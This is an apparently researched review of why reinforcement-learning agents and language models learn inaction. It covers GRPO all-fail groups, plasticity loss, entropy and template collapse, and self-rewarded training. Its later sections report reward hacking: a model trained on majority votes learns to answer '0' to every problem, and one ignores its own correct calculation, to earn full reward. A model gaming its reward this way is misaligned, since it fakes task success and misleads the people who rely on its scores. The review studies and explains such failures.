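By these numbers, trying should be worthwhile. An agent breaks even if it gets across once in 21 attempts, which means surviving each of the eight rows about 68% of the time. But an agent that has never got across has only lost points by trying.

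The agent's average reward started out negative, then settled at about zero. Tasrin and colleagues concluded that the agent had come to prefer taking no action, since getting zero reward is better than risking a negative one. They inferred this from the reward curve, which would look the same if the agent had stopped trying to cross but was still moving around somewhere safe.

The same type of agent did learn to play when Tasrin and colleagues rewarded it for reaching new rows and penalised it for waiting. It struggled for the first 3,000 episodes and began to improve around episode 4,000. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the result doesn't show whether the penalty was necessary.

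### Which conditions are necessary?

The obvious conditions for this kind of inaction are a penalty for trying, a place to rest without penalty, and no drive to explore. The maze experiments partly test whether these conditions produce it. The table gives the results for the five networks with memory.

| Version | Cost of trying | Early success | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible path, goal reward only | none | rare | 14–20% |
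| With a penalty for wrong steps | 1/128 per wrong step | none seen | 0% |
| With a reward for revisiting squares | missed reward only | rare | 2–7% |
| With the penalty and an exploration bonus | 1/128 per wrong step | within 10,000 steps where reported | 13–59% |
| Matching objects, with a penalty for moving | 1/845 per move | about half of guesses | 49–79% |

An explicit penalty for trying is common but not necessary. The reward for revisiting squares did nearly as much damage as the penalty, even though wrong steps went unpunished. The agent must have a reason to prefer something else to its attempts so far, and a small reward for a useless activity can provide one.

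The resting place can also carry a penalty, as long as it is smaller than the penalty for a failed attempt. An agent that loses points for every step may prefer to end the episode with a moderate penalty. But if waiting is penalized as much as trying and failing, failure gives the agent no reason to wait. A resting place with a low penalty is not enough to cause inaction, as the "done" action in the second maze shows. None of these experiments removed the resting place while leaving everything else the same, so the evidence for this condition is weaker than the argument for it.

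Exploration matters more, but random behaviour alone may not be enough. The agents in the invisible-path maze had high policy entropy, and the DDPG agents in Mountain Car had noise added to their actions or networks, but this randomness often failed to get them to the goal. How an agent explores also makes a difference. In a version of Mountain Car that doesn't end at the goal, *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) found that a car reached the goal area in 72% of episodes when it chose full power forward or backward at random and kept to each choice for ten steps.

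The same study also tested an agent that plans ahead using a learned model of the car. When its planning included a reward for learning about its surroundings, the agent reached the goal in the first episode of all ten runs. Without that reward, it reached the goal in the first episode of only five runs, while its model was still essentially random. It never reached the goal after the second episode because it stopped exploring once its model had become accurate.

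Early success may matter most. In the second maze, where half of all guesses were right, neither a penalty nor a distracting reward made the agents give up. In the DDPG experiments, every run that found the reward within the first 50 steps succeeded. Rare success doesn't always lead to inaction, since agents in the invisible-path maze still reached the goal 14–20% of the time when nothing discouraged them from looking. Agents risk falling into inaction when they have a reason to stop trying before their first success and explore too weakly to reach it in time.

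## What happens to learning when every attempt fails?

When every attempt fails, some training methods make no update, while others keep updating the network, which can damage it. The agent has not necessarily learned to be passive in either case.

### Why a group of failures gives no signal

The clearest case is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method for training language models. According to *OR Else* (2026), it was introduced in DeepSeekMath and later used at larger scale for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt, the model makes a group of G attempts. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline, so it needs no separate network to predict rewards. In the simplest version, the advantage of attempt i is

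Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward and r̄ is the group's mean. The standard version also divides by s, the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and one attempt in eight is correct. The mean reward is 0.125, so subtracting it gives the correct attempt an advantage of +0.875 and each wrong one −0.125. Dividing these by the standard deviation, 0.33, gives +2.65 and −0.38. Training makes the correct answer more likely with or without the division.

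If all eight attempts fail, the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so the second formula would give 0/0. Software avoids the division by zero by adding a small constant to the denominator or, as in *TRCA* (2026), by setting the advantage to zero. A harsher penalty doesn't help, because if every wrong answer earns −5, the mean is −5 and every advantage is still zero.

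One failed attempt may contain a single arithmetic error while another is nonsense, but a reward that depends only on the final answer is the same for both. *TRCA* therefore also scores the intermediate steps.

### How often a group is informative

A group is informative if it contains at least one success and one failure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of this is

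1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all attempts succeed and that all fail. For groups of eight, the results are:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that a group is informative | Average number of groups per informative one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.077 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 125 |

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the chance p that an attempt succeeds is small, a group of G attempts has roughly a G × p chance of being informative. Groups eight times as large are almost eight times as likely to be informative, but they take eight times as many attempts. If p is exactly zero, no group size is enough. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes that choosing prompts more cleverly can't create a gradient for such prompts and can only move effort to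 prompts that already have one.

A model's average success rate can hide how often every attempt at a prompt fails. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that a prompt with a 30% success rate has only a 0.33% chance of producing 16 failures in 16 attempts. But a model that succeeds 60% of the time on half of the prompts and never on the rest also averages 30%, and half of its groups of 16 attempts fail completely.

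### Why a stalled policy isn't necessarily passive

A model that writes long, wrong proofs will keep writing them if every advantage is zero. It will become passive only if something else changes its behaviour.

A penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, can change the policy even when every attempt fails. *Part I* (2025) explains that GRPO adds this penalty directly to the training objective instead of to each attempt's reward, so it still acts when all advantages are zero. The penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference model, so it favours trying if that model tried to solve the problem. It would encourage passivity only if the reference model was already passive.

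A length penalty is more dangerous. Suppose eight wrong answers differ only in length, and their penalties rise from 0 to 0.07 points in steps of 0.01. Without division by s, the standard deviation of the rewards, the shortest answer has an advantage of +0.035 and the longest −0.035, a weak push toward brevity. With the division, the advantages are +1.53 and −1.53. Making the penalty ten times smaller wouldn't change them, because s would shrink by the same factor. On problems the model can't solve, training would reward only brevity, which favours an empty answer. A format reward has a similar effect, but it favours correctly formatted answers.

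Ding (2026), in *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)*, claims that a prompt produces no gradient when every attempt at it fails. This may not hold strictly, because Ding's training recipe also penalized answers longer than 7,168 tokens (words or pieces of words). If one failed answer in a group exceeded that length, the total rewards would no longer be equal, and the group would push the model toward shorter answers.

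Engineers can also create a signal by penalizing failures. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) replace the observed success rate of an all-fail group with a cautious estimate that is never zero. After eight failures out of eight, the estimate is 0.1, so each failure has a negative advantage. Ding objects that such adjustments can only push a model away from the failures it has produced, never toward a success. Nothing directs the probability removed from those failures to a correct answer rather than an empty one. Zhang and colleagues' models didn't get less accurate, though, so the danger is not inevitable. It is greater when a model earns more for declining to answer than for a wrong answer, which is how some models learn to abstain from everything.

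### Updates from other prompts

A policy can also change on a stalled prompt because all prompts share the same network. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give a formula for the effect. If the model trains on answer y to prompt x, the log-probability of answer y′ to another prompt x′ changes by approximately

η × K × A(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of y, and K measures how similarly the two answers depend on the network's weights. If K is positive, reinforcing y also makes y′ more likely. When every attempt at a prompt fails, those attempts have A = 0, but attempts at other prompts in the batch can still change the model's answers to it.

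Nguyen and colleagues trained language models on about 40,000 maths problems. The models got better at solving test problems in a single attempt. But after about 300 training steps, they were less likely than the original models to solve a problem at least once in 256 attempts. Learning to solve some problems had made them less likely to solve others.

This can make a stall worse, since a lower success rate makes all-fail groups more common. But Ding notes that learning to solve moderately difficult problems may also eventually help an agent solve harder ones. Neither effect by itself leads an agent to learn inaction, although a habit of giving short or empty answers could spread between prompts in the same way.

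### A collapse with several possible causes

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, studied a model that got worse as its success rate fell. They calculated that once the success rate drops below 0.083, most groups of eight attempts have identical rewards and so give no learning signal. They left out format rewards, which could have hidden this lack of signal, and used no drift penalty in the main experiment.

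Researchers trained versions of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, on worked solutions, making between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data. More passes raised the model's success rate from 0.151 to 0.187 but lowered its policy entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, from 0.227 to 0.120. They then trained each version with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The version with the highest initial success rate did worst, with a best chance of 0.481 of solving a test problem within ten attempts, compared with 0.806 for the version that had made one pass.

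In one run, the most heavily trained version's success rate per attempt fell from 0.085 at step 50 to 0.020 at step 200. Aphale and Liu argue that the gradient vanished, and that momentum and weight decay then made the model worse. Momentum keeps moving the weights in the direction of earlier updates, and weight decay shrinks them slightly at every step. Both can act without any reward, so a policy's weights can still change even when every attempt fails.

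But they seem too weak to explain this collapse. The learning rate was one in a million, so even a fairly strong weight decay of 0.1 would shrink the weights by only 0.004% over the 400 training steps. If the training problems were about as hard as the test problems, around half of the groups were still informative when the decline began, and updates from those groups are a more likely cause. The model also partly recovered after step 200, with its chance of success within ten attempts rising from 0.176 to 0.331, so the gradient can't have disappeared entirely.

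A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, started with success rates of 0.35 to 0.41 and didn't collapse. This fits the predicted threshold, but the two models differ in other ways. Adding a drift penalty didn't rescue the collapsed model. Aphale and Liu measured whether the models succeeded, so their results don't show whether the collapsed model had stopped trying.

### How much do all-fail groups matter?

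Groups without a learning signal are common, but in many of them every attempt succeeded. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found groups with identical rewards in 59% of 16,882 training steps on maths problems, rising from 54% early in training to 62% late. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports a similar rise in agents that operate phone apps. Both counts include the successful groups, which become more common as a model improves, so the rise isn't evidence of more failure.

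How often every attempt fails varies widely, depending on how hard the problems are for the model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with standard GRPO, a model with 1.5 billion parameters got no correct answer on 34% of problems, and one with 7 billion got none on 24%. Ding counted 10,864 all-fail groups in five runs of 1,000 steps with 32 prompts per step, about 7% of the total.

These groups can also slow learning on the other prompts. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports that about 40% of the attempts in its training batches had zero advantage. Because the update averages over the whole batch, the gradient was 60% as large as it would have been without them. Stopping some attempts early reduced that share to 28% and made the gradient 16% larger. Many optimizers rescale gradients, though, so the effect on learning speed may be smaller.

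Zhang and colleagues also found that performance tended to be lower when every attempt failed on a larger share of problems, with a correlation of −0.86. They compared a stronger and a weaker variant of GRPO at several points during training. Each time, they recorded this share and divided each variant's test score by the better of the two scores.

This doesn't show that all-fail groups hold a model back, because a weaker model fails more problems anyway. The data also come from only two variants, and successive measurements of the same model aren't independent.

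A more direct test is to reduce the number of all-fail groups. Zhang and colleagues' method gives a problem extra attempts if the first eight fail. For the smaller model, this cut the all-fail share from 33.6% to 26.1%, but average accuracy rose only from 34.0% to 34.5%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.28). For the larger model, the share fell from 24.4% to 17.8% and accuracy rose from 46.9% to 48.0%, which was borderline significant. The method also changes which attempts the model trains on, so that gain may have another cause. The method reduced total training computation by nearly half. All-fail groups waste computation, but there is only weak evidence that they limit what a model eventually learns.

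### When failure damages the network

Equal rewards leave the policy unchanged in GRPO, but not in every method. In the one-dimensional task that Matheron and colleagues studied, training pushed the actor to full speed before it had found any reward. Methods that estimate values keep learning from zero rewards, because zero is still a target for the estimate.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and a network estimates that every state is worth 1. If the reward is always zero, the target for each state is 0.99 times the estimate for the next state. After 100 rounds of matching that target, the estimate has fallen to 0.37, and it continues toward zero.

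An estimate of zero is correct for an agent that never succeeds, but learning it can do lasting harm. The network's last hidden layer represents each state as a list of numbers, called features, and the output is a weighted sum of them. The network can output zero everywhere by shrinking the features to zero, which makes all states look the same. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) proved that this happens in an idealized model in which a very large number of outputs with fixed weights share the same features.

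In agents playing Atari games, the number of independent directions in which the agents' learned features varied fell consistently when rewards were sparse, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but not when they were frequent. In a version of *Pong* with fewer rewards, one agent learned to play only after its features had recovered.

Lyle and colleagues then added extra outputs to the network and trained them to keep matching a constant multiple of their initial values, which helps preserve the features. A simple agent that had never scored in *Montezuma's Revenge* began to score, although it still explored only by taking random actions. Late in training, it overtook a more sophisticated agent that lacked the extra outputs. Poor exploration therefore wasn't the only reason for the earlier failure. The extra outputs slowed learning in some other games, including *Asteroids*.

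### Dormant neurons

A network can also lose part of its ability to learn when neurons become inactive. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) call a neuron dormant if its average activity is below a chosen fraction of the average for its layer. They found that the number of dormant neurons grew during reinforcement learning and that these neurons tended to stay dormant.

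To find out why, the researchers trained a network to classify images. The number of dormant neurons fell when the labels stayed fixed but rose when they were repeatedly shuffled. The pattern was similar in agents learning from a fixed set of recorded games, where dormancy rose with the usual targets, which change during training, but fell with random targets that stayed fixed.

Random targets teach an agent nothing useful, so this experiment suggests that neurons become dormant more because targets change than because they are uninformative. Once an agent's value estimates have settled at zero, its targets barely change, so sustained failure alone shouldn't produce many dormant neurons. The agent's features may still collapse in the way Lyle and colleagues describe.

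Sokar and colleagues also trained a network with many dormant neurons to imitate a strong agent. Its performance deteriorated, while a new network given the same training kept improving. The old network may have differed from the new one in other ways, but resetting dormant neurons during training also improved agents' scores. If a network has been damaged like this, giving the agent an easier task may not be enough to restart learning.

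Changing targets can't be the only cause of the decline in learning ability. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that small language models, with 5 to 27 million parameters, eventually became worse at learning new material even when their training data didn't change over time. Network size alone doesn't explain the decline either. Lyle and colleagues had found earlier that bigger networks were more robust, but *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found rising dormancy and shrinking gradients in large networks unless many of their connections were removed.

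Plasticity loss can also be greatest early in training instead of building up gradually. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) found this pattern in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained agents on three simulated control tasks with added noise. In the hardest noisy settings, unstable value estimates were a bigger problem than plasticity loss. According to *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026), newer methods use neurons' gradients instead of their activity to choose which ones to reset, but these methods don't explain why networks lose the ability to learn.

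### Unrewarded subgoals

Reward density, the share of possible moves that earn a reward, can be a misleading guide to how likely an agent is to keep failing. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) showed this on a small map where 3 of the 101 possible moves reached the goal and earned a reward. Blocking up to four of the unrewarded moves raised the density to as much as 3/97, but an agent moving at random then reached the goal less often.

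A more serious difficulty arises when a necessary step earns no reward. Molinghen and Lenaerts studied a game in which several agents have to cross laser beams to reach an exit. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour so that others can pass, but a beam of another colour kills it. Agents gain 1 point for collecting a gem or reaching the exit and lose 1 for dying, but they get nothing for crossing a beam. Two methods designed to find useful subgoals did no better than a standard method for teams. Molinghen and Lenaerts suggest that both methods can use subgoals only if reaching them is rewarded.

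The penalty for dying also gives the agents a reason to stay away from the beams. The experiment measured how often agents reached the exit, so it doesn't show whether the unsuccessful ones had stopped trying to cross.

On a smaller map, Molinghen and Lenaerts added a reward for the first time each agent crossed each beam, in a form that doesn't change which policy is best. The agents learned a good policy much faster. When the researchers delayed this reward by one to four steps, the reward density stayed the same, but the agents did worse as the delay grew.

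## How do models collapse into repetitive or empty output?

Success can narrow the range of behaviour a model produces, just as failure can. Each reward makes the rewarded behaviour more likely, and a model gets most of its rewards from the behaviour it already produces most often. Its policy entropy then falls, sometimes almost to zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. Output that no longer depends on the question is a clearer warning of inaction than falling entropy, which doesn't establish inaction by itself.

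### How success reduces variety

Suppose a model has three ways to approach a maths problem. It uses method A 60% of the time, method B 10% and method C 30%. A and B always give the right answer and earn a reward of 1, while C is always wrong and earns 0. The average reward is 0.7, so the advantage, which is the reward minus the average, is +0.3 for A and B and −0.7 for C.

The network gives each method a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. In one update, each logit changes by

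learning rate × probability × advantage

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives this for an idealized policy with a separate logit for every action. With a learning rate of 1, A's logit rises by 0.18 but B's rises by only 0.03, because the model uses A six times as often. C's logit falls by 0.21. The new probabilities are 67.5% for A, 9.7% for B and 22.8% for C. B has become slightly less likely even though it always works, and entropy has fallen from 0.90 to 0.83.

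If small updates like this continue until C is down to 0.3%, B falls below 2%. The chance that B appears at least once in a group of eight attempts drops from 57% to about 12%, and training can't reinforce a method that doesn't appear. B's decline does no harm on this problem, because A works too, but the model may now rarely solve a harder problem that requires B.

Entropy generally falls when the more likely actions have higher advantages, and rises when rare actions do. Cui and colleagues express this as a covariance between an action's log-probability and its probability times its advantage. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the covariance stayed positive throughout, so entropy kept falling.

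Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, divide the updates to individual tokens into four cases:

| | In a correct answer | In a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| Unlikely token | entropy rises | entropy falls |

Likely tokens matter most because the model produces them most often. Rewarding them lowers entropy, and penalizing them spreads probability over the alternatives.

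In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a maths model on only part of its experience. Its entropy ended at 0.015 when they left out tokens with negative advantages, compared with 0.88 when they left out tokens with positive advantages. Ordinary entropy collapse therefore comes mainly from reinforcing success. Repeated failure tends to have the opposite effect, at least when the failures have negative advantages.

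### Does lost variety limit performance?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 language models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and coding problems. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, both figures were above 90%.

They found that a simple formula fits the relation between a model's test score R and its entropy H:

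R = −a × exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. The term exp(H) is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. When entropy is zero, exp(H) equals 1 and the score reaches its maximum, b − a.

For example, if a is 0.3 and b is 0.8, the score is 0.31 at an entropy of 0.5 and 0.47 at an entropy of 0.1. Reducing entropy to zero would raise the score only to 0.50.

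Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 training steps of several models, then used it to predict the scores over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three training algorithms gave the same curve.

But a good fit doesn't show that low entropy stops a model from improving. Entropy and performance both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve could connect them even if neither caused the other. Cui and colleagues studied training without measures to maintain entropy, and they say the relation may not be universal, since other researchers have seen different patterns.

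Jin and colleagues held a model's entropy close to its starting level, and its score on a maths competition kept rising, ending slightly above that of a model whose entropy had collapsed. The formula therefore describes a common course of training, but a model can improve without losing entropy.

### How well do the fixes work?

One fix, called Clip-Higher, loosens a limit that keeps GRPO from changing the policy too much. GRPO usually makes several updates from the same batch of attempts, and it stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20% relative to its value when the model produced the batch. A token that starts at 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, but one that starts at 90% can never reach it, because 20% more would be 108%. The limit therefore mostly holds back rare tokens. Clip-Higher raises it to 28%, so rare tokens in successful attempts can gain more probability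 from each batch.

Another fix is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its output varied. A fixed bonus is hard to set because a large one can make entropy shoot up and a small one has no effect. An adaptive bonus grows when entropy is below a target and shrinks when it is above. Jin and colleagues instead reduce the weight of tokens with positive advantages when entropy falls below the target. Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues, restricts updates on a few tokens with unusually high covariance.

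Jin and colleagues compared these methods on the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives averages over five sets of maths problems.

| Training | Entropy | Correct answers per attempt | Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| Standard GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Higher upper limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
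| Reweighted positive tokens | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Only negative or zero advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |
| Only positive or zero advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |

The fixes raise entropy but barely change accuracy per attempt. The two models in the bottom rows have almost the same accuracy, although their entropy differs sixtyfold. The last column varies more, with higher-entropy models solving more problems at least once in 64 attempts, as one would expect if variety helps a model find unusual solutions.

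Higher entropy also had a downside. Jin and colleagues tested the models on programming, although the models had trained only on maths. Standard GRPO got 12.4% of the answers right, compared with 5.9% for the version with the higher limit. On an instruction-following test, however, the models with more entropy tended to do better.

Larger models may benefit more from the two methods from Cui and colleagues. verl's *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of a training library, reports that the methods beat GRPO by 2.0% on average for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

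### Objections to the fixes

Hao and colleagues argue that these fixes are too crude. In their analysis, the change in entropy at a token depends on the advantage, the token's probability, the current entropy and whether the safety limit applies. Most fixes adjust only one or two of these, so entropy can keep collapsing at tokens the fixes don't affect.

One fix can make entropy fall faster. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds an entropy term to the advantage, which gives uncertain tokens larger updates. The idea is that words where reasoning can change direction, such as "however", tend to have high entropy. But Hao and colleagues found that larger updates amplify entropy changes in either direction, so they can speed up a fall that has already begun. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, the model trained with this method ended with an entropy of only 0.017, though it still got 45.5%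 of answers right per attempt, among the best results.

Hao and colleagues also dispute the covariance formula. Its correlation with the entropy changes they measured was only 0.04 to 0.08, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 for their own formula. Cui and colleagues had found that the covariance formula closely matched the changes in entropy over the course of training. Both results could be right if the formula follows the overall trend but predicts individual changes badly.

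Their alternative, STEER, predicts the entropy change at each token and gives less weight to tokens where the change would be large. It averaged 48.6% on six sets of maths problems, compared with 44.2% for GRPO and 44.0–45.7% for the other entropy fixes. However, OPO, which they list as a standard method rather than an entropy fix, scored 46.4%, higher than every entropy fix except STEER. Each result is an average of only two training runs.

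### The Echo Trap

Agents that act over several turns can collapse more severely. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to play simple games. The agent chooses between two options with different risks in Bandit, pushes boxes onto targets in Sokoban, and crosses slippery ice in Frozen Lake. It writes out its reasoning before it acts.

On Bandit and Sokoban, the agents improved at first and then got worse. Early in training on Bandit, they reasoned about what the options might mean and how much reward each might give, but later they wrote nearly the same text every time. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap because training reinforces phrases that happened to earn a reward until they replace other reasoning.

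Some warning signs came early. In one Frozen Lake run, the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task dropped sharply at step 40, but the average reward didn't collapse until step 90. A smaller spread isn't always bad, though, and performance was nearly optimal when the spread fell. Sudden jumps in gradient size came later, and the agents rarely recovered after them.

Entropy was a less consistent sign of collapse. It fell steadily in a healthy run on Frozen Lake, but often rose rapidly or changed erratically as models collapsed on Bandit and Sokoban.

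Training only on tasks with varied rewards helped prevent collapse. On Frozen Lake, dropping the quarter of tasks with the least varied rewards delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and dropping the least varied half prevented it. These results are for PPO, which trains a critic alongside the policy. GRPO benefited less.

The agents' written reasoning also shrank over 200 steps, from an average of 307 tokens to 90 on Sokoban and from 66 to 18 on Bandit. Agents trained on Sokoban without written reasoning did about as well as those trained with it, succeeding 20.7% of the time compared with 21.5%. On Bandit, however, leaving out the reasoning cut success on new options from 100% to 81%. Shorter reasoning can therefore be a sensible way to save tokens rather than a sign of giving up, but on some tasks it can hurt performance.

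### Varied output that ignores the question

A model can also produce varied text that has little to do with its input. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. They separate the total variety of a model's reasoning into two parts:

H(Z) = H(Z | X) + I(X; Z)

Here X is the input and Z is the reasoning. H(Z | X) measures how much the reasoning varies when the model gets the same input repeatedly. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much the reasoning reveals about which input the model received.

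Suppose there are four equally common puzzles. One model picks at random from the same four stock plans for every puzzle. Its variety within each puzzle is 1.386, the maximum for four options, but the mutual information between puzzle and plan is zero because its choice doesn't depend on the puzzle. A second model has a different plan for each puzzle and always uses it, so its variety within each puzzle is zero and its mutual information is 1.386. A monitor that measures only ordinary policy entropy would flag the second model, even though it is the first that ignores its input.

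Exact mutual information is impractical to calculate for long texts, so Wang and colleagues use a matching test. They take a piece of reasoning and calculate how likely the model would have been to write it in response to each prompt in a batch. If the reasoning depends on the input, this probability should usually be highest for the original prompt. With 64 prompts, random guessing would be right 1.6% of the time.

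During training, performance on this test fell before success rates did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best measure based on mutual information had a correlation of 0.39 with success, compared with between −0.11 and −0.14 for entropy. Checking the format of the output didn't help either, since some models produced almost perfectly formatted output that had little connection to the input.

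A correlation of 0.39 leaves many exceptions. In one Sokoban experiment, Wang and colleagues kept only the best and worst attempts at each puzzle. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, but their measure of dependence on the input fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

### Why templates take over

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to prompts where every attempt earns a similar reward. The entropy bonus and drift penalty used in training stay about equally strong whatever the rewards, so they dominate the update on such prompts.

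To test this, the researchers sorted Sokoban puzzles by how much the rewards varied between attempts, and trained a separate model on each quarter. The model trained on the quarter with the most varied rewards succeeded 21.1% of the time and scored 0.95 on a measure of dependence on the input. The model trained on the quarter with the least varied rewards succeeded 11.0% of the time and scored 0.73. Their entropies were similar, at 2.02 and 1.87.

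This is good evidence that uninformative rewards weaken the connection between reasoning and input. It is less clear that both extra terms contribute to this. An entropy bonus rewards variety whether or not it is relevant, but the drift penalty pulls the model back toward its original behaviour, which presumably depended on the question.

Leaving out prompts with little variation in reward usually helped. It raised the best success rate on Sokoban with PPO from 12.9% to 28.9%, but lowered the rate on Frozen Lake with GRPO from 70.9% to 67.9%. The method works best when some prompts are clearly more informative than others. On Frozen Lake, it stopped helping when the agent's moves had mostly random effects, because rewards then varied by luck.

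These results also suggest that engineers who use an entropy bonus to counter entropy collapse could restore normal entropy while the model keeps ignoring the question. In the *RAGEN-2* experiments, stronger bonuses changed the output's variety much more than its connection to the input.

### Why a constant answer can earn a perfect score

Checking answers is often impractical or impossible, so some systems compute rewards from the model's own outputs. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt each maths problem 32 times and treated its most common answer as correct. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if it gave that answer and 0 otherwise.

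Training a model on the majority vote among its own answers works when the most common answer is usually right. If a model is right 60% of the time and its errors are scattered, the vote almost always picks the right answer, and training makes that answer more common. But if the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 45% of the time, the vote will usually pick the wrong one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is right.

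A model rewarded for agreement among its own answers can do better still by ignoring the problem. If 20 of its 32 attempts give the same answer, its average reward is 20/32, or 0.63. If it answers "0" to every problem, its attempts all agree and it always earns 1. Solving every problem correctly would also earn 1, but answering "0" is much easier to learn.

Giving the same answer every time is a form of inaction, and it is optimal under this reward because no other behaviour gets a higher one. Training also has difficulty moving the model away from it, because once all the attempts agree, every advantage is zero and the reward gives the model no signal to change.

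### The rise and fall of self-training

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this way on three sets of problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate on separate competition problems as it had been before training. With two of the training sets, it matched the best results of a model trained with the correct answers. With the third and hardest, which had about 17,000 problems, it reached 75% of such a model's final performance.

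On the hardest set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the model's reward for agreeing with itself suddenly jumped. The model had begun to write a string of almost random tokens followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. A similar collapse occurred on one of the easier sets when training ran longer.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) also found sharp declines after majority-vote training in three models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that answered "0" to different science problems after 846 training steps. In one problem, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but still gave "0" as its final answer. It earned the full reward for this, so the reward no longer encouraged it to use the result of its calculation.

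A model can become certain of its answer to each problem without giving the same answer to all of them. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on just 30 competition problems, its answers to nearly every problem became consistent across attempts, but its accuracy didn't collapse. They suggest that the model quickly reached agreement on these few problems and then had nothing more to learn. With a large training set, the model keeps seeing new problems, so it is still rewarded for finding a shortcut that works on all of them.

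Problem difficulty also seems to matter. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that on hard problems, a model can learn to agree with itself more easily than it can learn the mathematics. When they trained on only the easiest third of the hardest set, the model didn't collapse, even after three passes through the data. Failure contributes most directly to empty output on hard problems, because a model that can't find the right answer can still earn a reward for consistency.

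### Keeping the reward honest

Shafayat and colleagues tested two other ways to prevent the collapse. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. Holding back 1% of the problems, or about 170, was enough. The other was to use fixed majority answers from the original model, so that a model that answers "0" to everything earns a reward only where the original majority answer was 0. With these fixed answers, training became stable and reached similar accuracy, but the answers can't improve as the model does.

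*Co-rewarding* tests a method that also uses rephrased versions of each question, and reports that it remained stable. Rephrasing may make a constant answer harder to learn, but it doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to give one. If the reward depends only on agreement between versions, a model that answers "0" to both would still earn the full reward.

Collapse isn't inevitable. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers haven't settled when training without correct answers works, and improvements can come from irrelevant rewards or from test problems that were in the model's earlier training data. An early rise in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model learned anything new from its own votes.

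### When the model also writes the problems

Some systems let a model generate its own training tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one in which the model both writes and solves problems, and the basic objective is the solver's average reward on them. A problem-writer that maximized only this reward would do best by writing problems the solver always gets right, such as 1 + 1.

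Rewarding the problem-writer when the solver fails creates the opposite incentive, which is to write impossible problems. The guide therefore recommends rewarding the writer for problems that are challenging but solvable. One simple reward with this property is p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate. It is 0.25 when the solver succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds 90% of the time, and zero for trivial or impossible problems.

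Drift in either direction can also stall the solver's learning under GRPO, because trivial and impossible problems both produce groups with identical rewards.

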